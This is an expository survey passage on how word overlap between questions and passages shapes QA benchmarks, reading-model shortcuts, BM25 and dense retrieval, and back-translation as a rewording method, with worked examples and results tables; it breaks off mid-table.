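Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this by adding a sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

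1. Change the question's meaning by replacing words with antonyms and swapping names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
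4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar, and have others remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer.

The sentence Jia and Liang added to a passage shares many words with the question but does not answer it. In one passage, John Elway is the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. They added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A version of the reading model BiDAF answered "John Elway" when asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it answered "Jeff Dean" after the sentence was added.

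AddSent lowered the average F1 of 16 published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. This drop somewhat overstates the effect, because AddSent tries up to five sentences on each system and keeps the most damaging one. A variant called AddOneSent picks one at random. It lowered the systems' average by about 29 points, to 46.6, while human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

The four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely took 96.6% of their new wrong answers from the added sentence. They were more likely to keep answering correctly when the original passage also matched the question closely. For the same version of BiDAF, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

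Two more tests in the same study showed that extra text confuses reading models by itself, but far more when it can include the question's own words. A search procedure assembled ten-word strings, mostly gibberish, that lowered each system's score the most. When the procedure could choose only from common English words, average F1 for the four systems fell from 75.7 to 46.1. When it could also use words from the question, F1 fell to 6.7.

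In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) reworded questions but left the passages unchanged. They looked for passages containing a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, then reworded the question using words that appear near the wrong answer. One passage says that 826 instalments of *Doctor Who* "have been televised since 1963" and that filming for HDTV began with a 2009 special. The original question, "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", led to the correct answer, 2009. The reworded question, "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", led to 1963.

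Gan and Ng wrote 56 such questions by hand. For comparison, they produced 1,062 mild paraphrases by machine and kept only those that two human judges accepted. The scores measure exact match.

| Reader | Original of the 56 | Reworded towards a wrong answer | Original of the 1,062 | Mildly paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.1 | 57.1 | 83.6 | 79.9 |
| DrQA | 71.4 | 39.3 | 67.3 | 65.3 |
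| BiDAF | 75.0 | 30.4 | 67.8 | 63.8 |

Rewording the questions alone lowered scores by 2 to 4 points, but rewording them to match the wrong part of the passage lowered scores by 25 to 45. BERT's 25-point drop represents only 14 of the 56 questions, and Gan and Ng chose passages where such rewording was possible and give no human score for these questions. Still, the drop is hard to explain by general sensitivity to rewording, and it shows that BERT relied on shared words despite the small gap in Shinoda and colleagues' test set.

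These experiments change the shared words but keep the right answer the same, so they give evidence about what caused the errors. They don't measure how often the models would fail on ordinary passages, which rarely contain a sentence as misleading as the one about Jeff Dean. Later systems have done better on AddSent but still score lower on it than on SQuAD. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports exact match of 85.5 on SQuAD and 68.9 on AddSent for ELECTRA-base, a model from 2020. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that newer language models can still make mistakes when the context contains distracting text.

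### Why training favours the shortcut

A reading model learns whatever lowers its error on the training questions. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how this leads to word matching by making two versions of the same SQuAD items, one with a shortcut and one without.

The word-matching data was built from sentences that contained the answer and at least 75% of the question's words, not counting stop words. Each sentence was paraphrased by back-translation, from English to German to Chinese and back to English, and the paraphrase was kept only if it contained at most 25% of the question's words. For example, one question is "Who was rated as the most powerful female musician?" The original sentence says that *Forbes* "rated Beyonce as the most powerful female musician", and the paraphrase says that *Forbes* "named Beyonce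 as the most influential music creator". The challenging version of the passage contains only the paraphrase, while the shortcut version also contains the original sentence, so a model can answer by matching words.

In a second set of pairs, the shortcut is to find the answer by its type. For these pairs, Lai and colleagues paraphrased the question instead. In the shortcut version, they also deleted every sentence containing another candidate of the right type, so the passage for a "who" question might name only one person.

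They trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures in which the share of shortcut versions ranged from 0% to 90%. In both sets, both readers did worse on the challenging versions as that share rose. With the type shortcut, BiDAF's F1 on challenging questions fell from 69 with no shortcut versions in training to 55 with 90%. BiDAF could therefore learn something about paraphrases, but it learned less when an easier method worked for most questions.

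The shortcuts were also quicker to learn. BERT reached an F1 of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps when all of them had the type shortcut, and after 350 when none did. The shortcuts also required fewer units. When Lai and colleagues blocked some of the units in BERT's last layer, 96 working units were enough for an F1 of 91 on the shortcut versions, compared with 384 on the challenging versions.

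Lai and colleagues suggest that reading models learn shortcuts because of how they are trained. Training adjusts a model in small steps, each of which reduces its average error. Early in training, matching words or answer types reduces that error fastest. Once the model answers most questions this way, the few left contribute little to the average, so further training does little to teach it anything harder. In their experiments, a performance gap between shortcut and challenging questions opened early. It usually narrowed somewhat later when only 10% of the training questions had shortcuts, but mostly stayed wide when 90% did.

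Back-translation made some of the challenging versions faulty. In a sample of 80 questions, four had no correct answer because of a bad paraphrase, and six of the 36 answerable challenging questions could be answered without recognising a paraphrase. These flaws affect the scores, but they can't explain why performance on the same test questions fell as the share of shortcuts in training rose.

If models match words because of the mix of questions they were trained on, changing that mix should reduce the problem. Gan and Ng added 25,000 machine-generated training questions, reworded using phrases that appear near wrong answers in the passage. BERT's exact match on the 56 difficult questions rose from 57.1 to 69.6, still well below its 82.1 on the original versions. DrQA gained less than two points on the difficult questions.

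New training examples can also introduce a new shortcut. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model's F1 was only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a BiDAF without the extra training. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

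## How does overlap help retrievers, and which ones does it favour?

Retrievers, like readers, can use words shared by the question and passage as a shortcut. BM25 relies entirely on these shared words. Dense retrievers can also match synonyms, but their training often rewards word matching too.

### BM25 by hand

Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out the theory behind BM25. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020) gives the version in Lucene, a widely used search library:

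score(D, Q) = Σᵢ IDF(qᵢ) × f(qᵢ, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(qᵢ, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D|/avgdl)]

IDF(qᵢ) = log(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

The sum runs over the words qᵢ of the question Q. IDF is again the inverse document frequency, in a slightly different form, where n of the collection's N documents contain the word. The rest depends on f(qᵢ, D), the number of times qᵢ occurs in the document D, and on the document's length |D| compared with the average, avgdl.

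BM25's settings k₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. The first, k₁, limits the benefit of repeating a word. In a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's IDF by 1 and two occurrences multiply it by 1.375, but the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. The second, b, controls the penalty for length. In a document twice the average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by only 0.71.

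Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents with an average of eight words, and the question is "Who painted the lantern room?" Two of the documents are:

- A: "Ada Brill painted the lantern room in 1904."
- B: "Tom Reed painted the dining room blue, then painted the guest room."

Document A has the average length, so each match counts its full IDF. Document B has 12 words and contains "painted", "the" and "room" twice each, so each of these matches counts 2 × 2.2/(2 + 1.2 × 1.375), or 1.21 times its IDF. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

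| Word | Documents containing it | IDF | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who | 300 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| painted | 100 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.77 |
| the | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| lantern | 5 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 0 |
| room | 200 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.94 |
| Total | | | 9.11 | 4.71 |

A ranks first by a wide margin. If the question is "Who painted the lamp room?" instead, A loses the 5.20 points for "lantern" and drops to 3.91, while B stays at 4.71 and ranks first. Question–context lexical overlap with A falls only from 4/5 to 3/5, but A's BM25 score falls by 57%.

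Replacing "painted" with "decorated" lowers the overlap by the same amount, yet A still scores higher, 6.81 to 1.94. The effect of a paraphrase on BM25 therefore depends heavily on which words it replaces.

BM25 never retrieves a document that shares no words with the query. *CeQe* (2026) points out that re-scoring BM25's results can't recover a document that isn't among them. *CeQe* describes combining BM25 with dense retrieval as the default in current systems that retrieve documents for a language model.

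### How a dense retriever learns

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, introduced DPR, an influential early dense retriever. It has two BERT networks, one for questions and one for passages. Each turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers, and the similarity between question q and passage p is the dot product of their vectors:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

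The passage vectors don't depend on the question, so a system can compute them in advance. For training, each question comes with a right passage p⁺ and several wrong ones pⱼ⁻. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

L = −log [exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / (exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ⁻)))]

If the right passage has a similarity of 5 and two wrong ones have 4 and 3, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Raising the right passage's similarity to 7 lowers the loss to 0.07.

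DPR trains on 128 questions at a time, and most of the wrong passages for each question are reused right passages from the other 127. These are usually about a different topic, so a retriever could reject many of them just because they share no words with the question. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore added one harder passage per question, a high-ranking BM25 result that doesn't contain the answer. This raised top-5 accuracy on the development set of Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches, from 55.8% to 65.8%.

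A dense retriever can learn to match synonyms because its training loss falls when a question moves closer to its right passage than to the others, whether or not the question and passage share words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* and a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron".

For the same reason, the retriever can learn to rely on shared words if the right passages in its training data tend to repeat the question's words. Word matching selected some of those passages for DPR. Three of its five benchmarks supplied only questions and answers, so Karpukhin and colleagues treated BM25's highest-ranked passage containing the answer as the right one. If none of BM25's first 100 results contained the answer, they discarded the question.

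DPR still ranked passages very differently from BM25. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) measured their agreement with rank-biased overlap, which scores the similarity of two ranked lists from 0 to 1 and gives the top results more weight. Their agreement was 0.10 on Natural Questions and 0.08 on SQuAD. A dense retriever trained to imitate BM25 reached 0.51 and 0.45, so how much a dense retriever relies on matching words depends partly on what it was trained to do.

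DPR could also miss important words. For a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, it returned a passage about an actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl. BM25 matched the rare name and found the right passage.

### Why BM25 won on SQuAD

Karpukhin and colleagues compared the two retrievers on 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. The table gives top-20 accuracy, the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages retrieved contained the answer.

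| Benchmark | BM25 | DPR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 78.4 | +19.3 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 73.2 | +18.2 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 79.4 | +12.5 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 79.8 | +8.9 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 63.2 | −5.6 |

The choice of retriever also affected the accuracy of the final answers. On SQuAD, exact match was 38.1 with BM25's passages and 29.8 with DPR's. On Natural Questions, it was 32.6 with BM25's and 41.5 with DPR's.

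Karpukhin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the SQuAD result. The annotators wrote the questions after seeing the passages, and the resulting overlap gave BM25 a clear advantage. The questions also come from so few articles that they make a very uneven training sample.

Two further results make overlap the more convincing explanation. A DPR trained on the other four benchmarks, which avoids SQuAD's narrow training data, did even worse on SQuAD, at 51.6%. A DPR trained only on Natural Questions still beat BM25 by about 15 points on both WebQuestions and CuratedTREC, so unfamiliar questions alone don't explain the low SQuAD score either. However, those two benchmarks may resemble Natural Questions more than SQuAD does, and the comparison didn't test the effect of overlap directly by rewording SQuAD's questions.

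### Literal matches in newer dense retrievers

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) later tested directly whether dense retrievers give higher scores to exact matches. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, they built 250 questions from a collection of annotated facts and varied the form of a name. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", one document calls the architect "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun", but both give his date of birth.

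The retrievers consistently gave higher scores to documents that used the same form of a name as the question. When questions used the short form, the paired t-statistic (the average difference in score divided by its standard error) was 14.4 for a version of Contriever and 16.6 for Dragon+. A value of about 2 is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The t-statistic doesn't measure how often this preference would push the right document out of the top results.

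Fayyaz and colleagues also ran a much harder test with pairs of documents. One document repeated the name from the question and added a sentence about it, but didn't contain the answer. The other contained the answer in a sentence with four unrelated sentences on either side. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. Word matching isn't the only cause, because the wrong document was also shorter and had its relevant words at the start, and the retrievers favoured both features in separate tests.

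Two papers from 2026 suggest that training weakens this dependence without removing it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that models trained to compare texts by meaning still gave inflated similarity scores to texts with similar words but different meanings. *Retrieved but not ranked* tested retrieval of mathematical content with the same structure but different wording. When the wording was heavily disguised, dense retrieval never ranked a correct result first, although correct results appeared further down.

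Some evidence suggests that better dense retrievers depend less on shared words. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) tested retrieval of classical Arabic poetry and found that BM25 was the only system whose success depended more on word overlap than on similarity of meaning. On one of its two datasets, the better dense models were less sensitive to word overlap, but this trend is based on nine models and did not appear on the other dataset.

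A dense retriever that does well without shared words may be using a different shortcut. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight dense retrievers on passages that differed only in the answer they contained. The retrievers tended to score passages higher when they contained the answer that the underlying model rated as more likely, even when the passage stated the wrong relation between that answer and the subject of the question. Such a retriever could find the right passage for a well-known fact by recalling the answer, however thoroughly the question was reworded.

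### Overlap in the relevance labels

A benchmark can also favour BM25 through its relevance labels, which record the documents that count as relevant to each query. Annotators can't check every document against every query, so they usually judge only the documents that existing search systems return. The benchmark treats the others as irrelevant. If those systems matched words, a relevant document that shares no words with the query is likely to remain unlabelled, and a dense retriever that finds it gets no credit.

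Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) found signs of this problem in many of the 18 datasets in their retrieval benchmark, BEIR. For Signal-1M, a collection of tweets, seven of the eight methods for finding candidates relied on word matching. Across BEIR, BM25 had a higher average score than all four dense retrievers tested, so it matters whether the labels gave BM25 an unfair advantage.

Thakur and colleagues checked this on TREC-COVID, a set of 50 queries about COVID-19 research. They counted how many of each system's first ten results had no label, then judged 980 unlabelled query–document pairs without knowing which system had returned them.

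| Retriever | Top-ten results without a label | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| ANCE (dense) | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B (dense) | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| DPR (dense) | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |

Adding the missing labels moved ANCE from just below BM25 to well above it. The effect may be larger in other datasets, because TREC-COVID's original annotators had already judged results from many different systems to reduce this kind of bias. But missing labels don't explain all of BM25's lead, since TAS-B and DPR still scored below it.

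### Titles and column names as keys

Tables contain less text for a retriever to match than passages do, and much of it is repeated in other tables. For the question "How many gold medals did Norway win at the 1994 Winter Olympics?", the medal tables for other years also have "Nation" and "Gold" columns and a row for Norway, and the year may appear only in the title. A few words of the title can therefore be enough to identify the table, and BM25 gives those words a high weight because they are rare.

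Ji, Glenn and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *TARGET*. They report recall@10, which is the same as top-10 accuracy for the first three benchmarks below. Spider and BIRD test systems that write SQL, and their questions can require several tables, so recall@10 there is the share of those tables in the top 10 results. The dense retriever is Stella, a relatively small open model.

| Benchmark | BM25 with title | BM25 without title | Dense, column names and rows | Dense, column names only |
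|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA | 0.967 | 0.592 | 0.963 | 0.658 |
| FeTaQA | 0.082 | 0.084 | 0.741 | 0.208 |
| TabFact | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.824 | 0.506 |
| Spider | 0.544 | 0.491 | 0.657 | 0.648 |
| BIRD | 0.700 | 0.616 | 0.961 | 0.932 |

On OTT-QA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, BM25 found nearly every table when titles were included and missed about 40% when they weren't. Ji and colleagues checked the questions by hand and attribute the high score to how closely the questions match the titles. Titles made no difference in FeTaQA and TabFact, where they are only file labels such as "example-10461". The lack of descriptive titles can't fully explain BM25's score of 0.08 on FeTaQA, though, since it still scored 0.59 on OTT-QA without titles.

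Column names can also help a retriever find the right table. Ji and colleagues found that the questions in Spider and BIRD closely resemble the column names, and on these datasets the dense retriever did almost as well with column names alone as with the rows included. A question that mentions several columns of a database may fit few other tables. On OTT-QA, whose questions are less tied to column names, leaving out the rows lowered recall from 0.963 to 0.658.

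A key can't identify the right table when several tables share it. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built groups of nearly identical tables, only one of which could answer the question. The best dense retriever ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of queries, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. Rewording the queries changed little. Most of the retrievers did no better than chance at picking the answer table from within the right group, so reducing overlap would not address this weakness.

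### Near-quotations in court judgments

Courts repeat set phrases, so legal writing might suit BM25 well. Mori, Yih and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval*, using judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Each query was a paragraph that cites earlier paragraphs, often quoting or closely paraphrasing them, and the retriever had to find the cited paragraphs. The table gives the percentage found among the first 1, 5 and 20 results.

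| Retriever | First result | First 5 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 35.5 | 63.6 | 80.4 |
| Ada-v2, OpenAI's general-purpose dense model | 37.3 | 61.3 | 75.5 |
| SBERT, a small dense model | 31.4 | 52.1 | 64.9 |
| SBERT trained on the judgments | 41.8 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| LegalSBERT trained on the judgments | 42.0 | 68.6 | 81.8 |

BM25 beat most of the general-purpose dense models, but training dense models on the court's own citations reversed the result on most measures. SBERT gained more than ten points in each column.

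Unexpectedly, overlap was lower when only BM25 found the cited paragraph in the first five results (an average of 42 three-word sequences shared with the query) than when Ada-v2 found it too (56). Both retrievers found near-copies easily, but BM25 did better when only part of a long query quoted the cited paragraph, probably because Ada-v2 has to represent the whole query in a single vector. For example, one query dealt with both human rights and rules on arrest warrants. It cited a paragraph about the warrant rules, but four of Ada-v2's first five results were about human rights.

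This doesn't mean that BM25 generally does better with less overlap. Even 42 shared three-word sequences is a lot for a query of about 100 words, and paragraphs that only Ada-v2 found may have shared fewer. Mori and colleagues also warn that using citations as relevance labels favours word matching, because lawyers rarely search with quotations from the text they need.

### Reading a high BM25 score

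A high BM25 score on a benchmark shows that the words in its questions are often enough to find the right source in that collection. BM25 ignores word order and synonyms, so neither can have contributed. The result may not carry over to a larger collection, where more wrong sources contain the same words, or to one without informative titles.

The score doesn't show that the overlap is artificial, since users in some fields do repeat the source's words. It also doesn't show that the questions are easy to answer once the retriever has found the source. "How many years after Ada Brill painted the lantern room did a storm close the harbour?" contains enough rare words for BM25 to find the passage about the harbour, but the reader still has to subtract 1904 from 1922.

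BM25 can also get a high score while missing relevant documents. In *IdioLink* (2026), a benchmark for finding texts that express the same meaning as an idiom, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 0.59 but an R-precision of only 0.36. R-precision is the share of the top R results that are relevant, where R is the number of relevant documents for the query. BM25 ranked texts containing the idiom near the top, but often missed those that expressed its meaning in other words.

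Comparing BM25 with a dense retriever before and after rewording the questions, on the same collection and labels, gives better evidence about overlap than a single score. If BM25 loses much more accuracy than the dense retriever, the lost word matches are the likely cause. If both lose about the same amount, the rewording may have made the questions vague or changed their meaning.

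## How does back-translation reword a question, and how much does it change?

Back-translation rewords a question by translating it into another language, called the pivot language, and back again. It tends to change common words and word order but leave names and numbers unchanged. It also changes the meaning of some questions.

### Translating out and back

A neural translation system takes in the whole question and produces the translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability based on the question and the words it has produced so far. The probability of a complete translation g of a question q is the product of these steps:

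p(g | q) = Πₜ p(gₜ | g₁ … gₜ₋₁, q)

Decoding means choosing a translation based on these probabilities, usually by searching for the most probable one. The translation back into English works the same way, but uses only g, not the original question.

The wording changes because several English expressions often have the same translation in the pivot language. "Zip code", "postal code" and "postcode" can all become "Postleitzahl" in German. Suppose the system that translates back into English gives "postal code" a probability of 0.5, "zip code" 0.3 and "postcode" 0.2. It then produces "postal code" whichever expression was in the original question. A question that already contained "postal code" keeps it, so back-translation mainly replaces less common wording with more common wording.

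*Learning to Paraphrase for Question Answering* (Dong, Mallinson and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example, in which words are reduced to their basic forms. "What be the zip code of the largest car manufacturer" became "what be the postal code of the biggest automobile manufacturer". Three expressions changed, but "manufacturer" and the structure of the question stayed the same.

Back-translation leaves most names, numbers and technical terms unchanged because they usually have one accepted translation or look the same in both languages, so there are few alternatives when translating back. This limits the effect on BM25, because names are often the most important words in its scores.

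The system that translates the question back also has no access to the passage or table containing the answer, so a new word in its output can create a match with that text as well as remove one.

Back-translation can lose meaning in the same way it loses wording. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation*, point out that Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she". "She went to the store" can therefore return from Turkish as "He went to the store", even though the translation in each direction is correct.

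### Choosing the pivot language

German is a common pivot language for English questions. Dong and colleagues chose it because Jonathan Mallinson and colleagues had found that it worked better than other languages in a range of paraphrasing experiments. *Privacy Policy Question Answering Assistant* (2021) relied on the same finding and used Google Translate to reword users' questions. *Open-WikiTable* also used German.

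Other evidence suggests that the choice of pivot language matters little among well-supported European languages. In *ParaNMT-50M*, Wieting and Gimpel (2017) report that earlier work found little difference between Czech, German and French, but much larger differences between types of text.

A wider range of pivot languages gives a wider range of results. In *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026) back-translated Spanish medical questions through five languages. The purpose was to check translation quality rather than to reword the questions, but the ChrF and BERTScore results also indicate how much of the original text returned. ChrF compares short sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100, and BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model computes for the words.

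| Pivot | ChrF | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 88.5 | 0.965 |
| French | 84.6 | 0.951 |
| English | 83.5 | 0.950 |
| Basque | 82.2 | 0.944 |
| Kazakh | 71.0 | 0.901 |

Italian, a close relative of Spanish, changed the text least. But Basque is unrelated to Spanish and scored almost the same as English, so relatedness can't be the whole explanation. Kazakh changed the wording most and also had the lowest BERTScore, which suggests that some of the extra changes are errors.

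### Beam search, sampling and several pivots

Most systems decode with beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial translations at each step and can return k complete ones. *QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018) used k = 5 in both directions, translating each English sentence into five French sentences and each of those into five English ones, for a total of 25 paraphrases.

Sampling instead draws each word at random according to its probability. In the earlier example, it would return "postcode" one time in five. This gives more variety but also selects improbable and possibly wrong words more often. Yu and colleagues suggested sampling to diversify their paraphrases but did not test it.

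A system can also combine several translations of the same question. Dong and colleagues argue that relying on a single translation is risky because it may be wrong. They kept the K best German translations, g₁ to g_K, and let all of them influence each word of the paraphrase:

p(q′ | g₁ … g_K) = Πₜ Σₖ p(gₖ | q) × p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, gₖ)

Here yₜ is the t-th word of the paraphrase q′. Each German translation counts in proportion to its own probability.

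Suppose the question is "Which bank is next to the harbour?" The most probable German translation uses "Bank", which can also mean "bench", and has a weight of 0.6. Another translation uses "Geldinstitut", which means only a financial institution, and has a weight of 0.4. The return system's probabilities for the second word of the paraphrase might be:

| Word | From "Bank" | From "Geldinstitut" | Combined |
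|---|---|---|---|
| bench | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| bank | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

With only the first translation, the paraphrased question would be about a bench. The combination avoids this error, but only by restoring the original word.

Another option is to use several pivot languages, which *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) describes as a way to get several paraphrases of the same text. However, the paraphrases may be nearly identical. Perełkiewicz, Dadas and Poświata (2025), in *SMCLM*, back-translated questions from the website Quora through French, German, Spanish, Italian and Hungarian. When they compared each paraphrase with the other four, BLEU on sequences of up to three words averaged 0.82. For five paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, it averaged 0.32.

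### Filtering the output

Back-translation sometimes returns a near-copy and sometimes an error, so many researchers filter its output. Dong and colleagues discarded paraphrases that differed from the original only in stop words or punctuation. Lai and colleagues' 25% limit on shared question words also removed near-copies.

To filter out translation errors, Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, discarded questions whose back-translation had a BLEU score below 0.30 against the original. This removed two items whose Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions, but the same rule would also discard a correct paraphrase that used completely different words.

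Selecting paraphrases only for low word overlap can let in mistranslations, which also share few words with the original question. A filter for benchmark questions therefore needs to check meaning separately, preferably by testing whether the recorded answer is still correct.

### From translation training to test questions

Researchers used translation to find paraphrases well before neural systems. Bannard and Callison-Burch (2005) collected English phrases that shared a foreign translation, assuming they meant the same thing. According to the 2009 survey, complete translation systems can serve the same purpose without modification, but errors in either direction can spoil the paraphrase.

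In machine translation, "back-translation" often means a related technique that translates text only once. Rico Sennrich and colleagues popularized it for neural systems in 2016. To train an English-to-German system, for example, researchers machine-translate ordinary German text into English and use the resulting pairs as extra training data.

In 2017, Mallinson and colleagues adapted paraphrasing through a pivot language to neural translation. Wieting and Gimpel then produced more than 50 million English paraphrase pairs from Czech texts that already had English translations. They translated the Czech into English again and paired each new translation with the existing one. One pair is "it was good in spite of the taste" and "despite the flavor, it felt good". In 2018, Prabhumoye and colleagues used back-translation to change the style of a text.

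Also in 2018, Yu and colleagues used back-translation to enlarge SQuAD's training set. They reworded the passages but not the questions, to avoid changing what a question meant. Since the exact answer might no longer appear in the new passage, a program looked for the most similar stretch of text. In one example, the answer "Department of Pre-Professional Studies" became "Department of Preparatory Studies".

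A training set can tolerate some errors of this kind. Yu and colleagues raised their model's F1 on SQuAD's development set from 82.7 to 83.8 by training it on three parts original data, one part back-translated through French and one part back-translated through German. With one part original data, two parts French and one part German, F1 was 83.1. They attribute the lower score to noise in the back-translated text.

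Better results after training on back-translations don't necessarily mean that the new wording helped. In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) trained small models to recognize emotions in Reddit comments and added examples of the five rarest emotions. Adding back-translations from DeepL, a commercial translation service, raised one model's average F1 from 0.458 to 0.494, but adding plain copies of the same comments raised it to 0.481.

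Altering a test set is riskier because the paraphrase replaces the original question while the recorded answer stays the same. If the paraphrase changes the question's meaning, the benchmark can mark a correct response as wrong. The resulting drop in scores may look like the effect of removing a shortcut.

### How far the words move

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, were among the few to measure how much back-translation changes benchmark questions. They used the paraphrases to help a program predict whether a reading model's answer was correct. They used French and German as pivot languages and kept four candidates from beam search. The average BLEU between original and back-translated text was above 0.55 on every benchmark, for both questions and passages, and they describe the changes as relatively minor.

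One of their questions from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that adds unanswerable questions, changed from "In what country is Normandy located?" to "What country is Normandy in?" The BLEU score for this pair is 0.58 without capitals and punctuation. The paraphrase drops "located" and adds no new words, so a program that counts words would get nearly the same result for both questions.

Results for individual questions can differ widely from the average. For example, "When did Edward return?" became "When did Edward come back?" The paraphrase replaces only one word, but its BLEU score without smoothing is 0 because the two questions share no four-word sequence.

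Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 reworded questions from SQuAD 2.0 by hand. The meaning stayed the same in 71, changed in 12 and was hard to judge in 17. In one error, back-translation dropped "in big O notation" from a question about how to write a formula, so the question no longer specified what kind of answer was needed. In another, it changed "Norman architecture" to "Norman's building".

Zhang and colleagues found that errors in names were common, such as "John Calvin" becoming "Jean Calvin". "Jean Calvin" is the French name of the same person, so the answer might not change, but an exact word match would be lost. The recorded answer may therefore still be right for some of the 12 changed questions. If it were wrong for all of them, a perfect reader would lose 12 points for reasons unrelated to lexical overlap.

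Zhang and colleagues compared French and German as pivot languages by measuring how often their program correctly predicted whether an answer was right. With reworded questions, it was correct 72.5% of the time for French and 72.8% for German on one pair of benchmarks. This similar accuracy doesn't establish that the two languages changed the wording equally.

More recently, Lin and colleagues examined Chinese versions of 228 exam questions from MMMLU and 100 reading-comprehension questions from Belebele, both originally English benchmarks. The Chinese translations already existed, so they only needed to translate the questions back into English, which they did with the language model deepseek-chat. Average BLEU against the original English was 0.568 for MMMLU and 0.404 for Belebele.

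The MMMLU figure is close to the one from 2021, despite a newer system and a pivot language much less similar to English. The studies used different texts, so the similarity doesn't show that the pivot and the system made no difference.

Lin and colleagues also compared the accuracy of three OpenAI models on the original and back-translated items, leaving out items with low BLEU scores. Accuracy was an average of 2.2 percentage points lower on the back-translated items, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 4.4. They caution that translation errors and unnatural English could have contributed to the drop.

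### Does better translation mean less rewording?

A translation system is meant to preserve meaning, and the safest way to do that is to repeat the question. For example, when Thompson and Post used a multilingual translation system to "translate" English into English, beam search mostly returned copies or near-copies.

To get real paraphrases, they lowered the probability of words that would repeat part of the input. They subtracted αn⁴ from a word's log probability if it would complete a sequence of n words from the input. With α = 0.003, repeating a single word barely lowers its probability. When four words in a row are repeated, the fourth word receives the penalties for all four lengths, which add up to 0.003 × (1 + 16 + 81 + 256), or 1.06, and cut its probability to about a third of what it was.

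Human judges rated the results for 200 sentences. As α increased, the wording differed more from the original, but the paraphrases became less similar in meaning and less often grammatical. At α = 0.003, the paraphrases averaged 87.5 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. A system trained on paraphrases made by translating Czech text scored 81.0 with the same amount of rewording, so the loss of meaning depends on the system as well as on how much it rewords. Thompson and Post suspect that ambiguities in the Czech text caused some of the errors.

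Wieting and Gimpel's paraphrase pairs show a similar pattern. Wieting and Gimpel scored each pair's similarity using word vectors, then had two experts judge 100 pairs from each of five score ranges. The last column gives the average share of three-word sequences that the two sentences in a pair had in common.

| Similarity score | Same meaning, out of 100 | Shared three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
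| Up to 0.2 | 2 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 15 | 0.02 |
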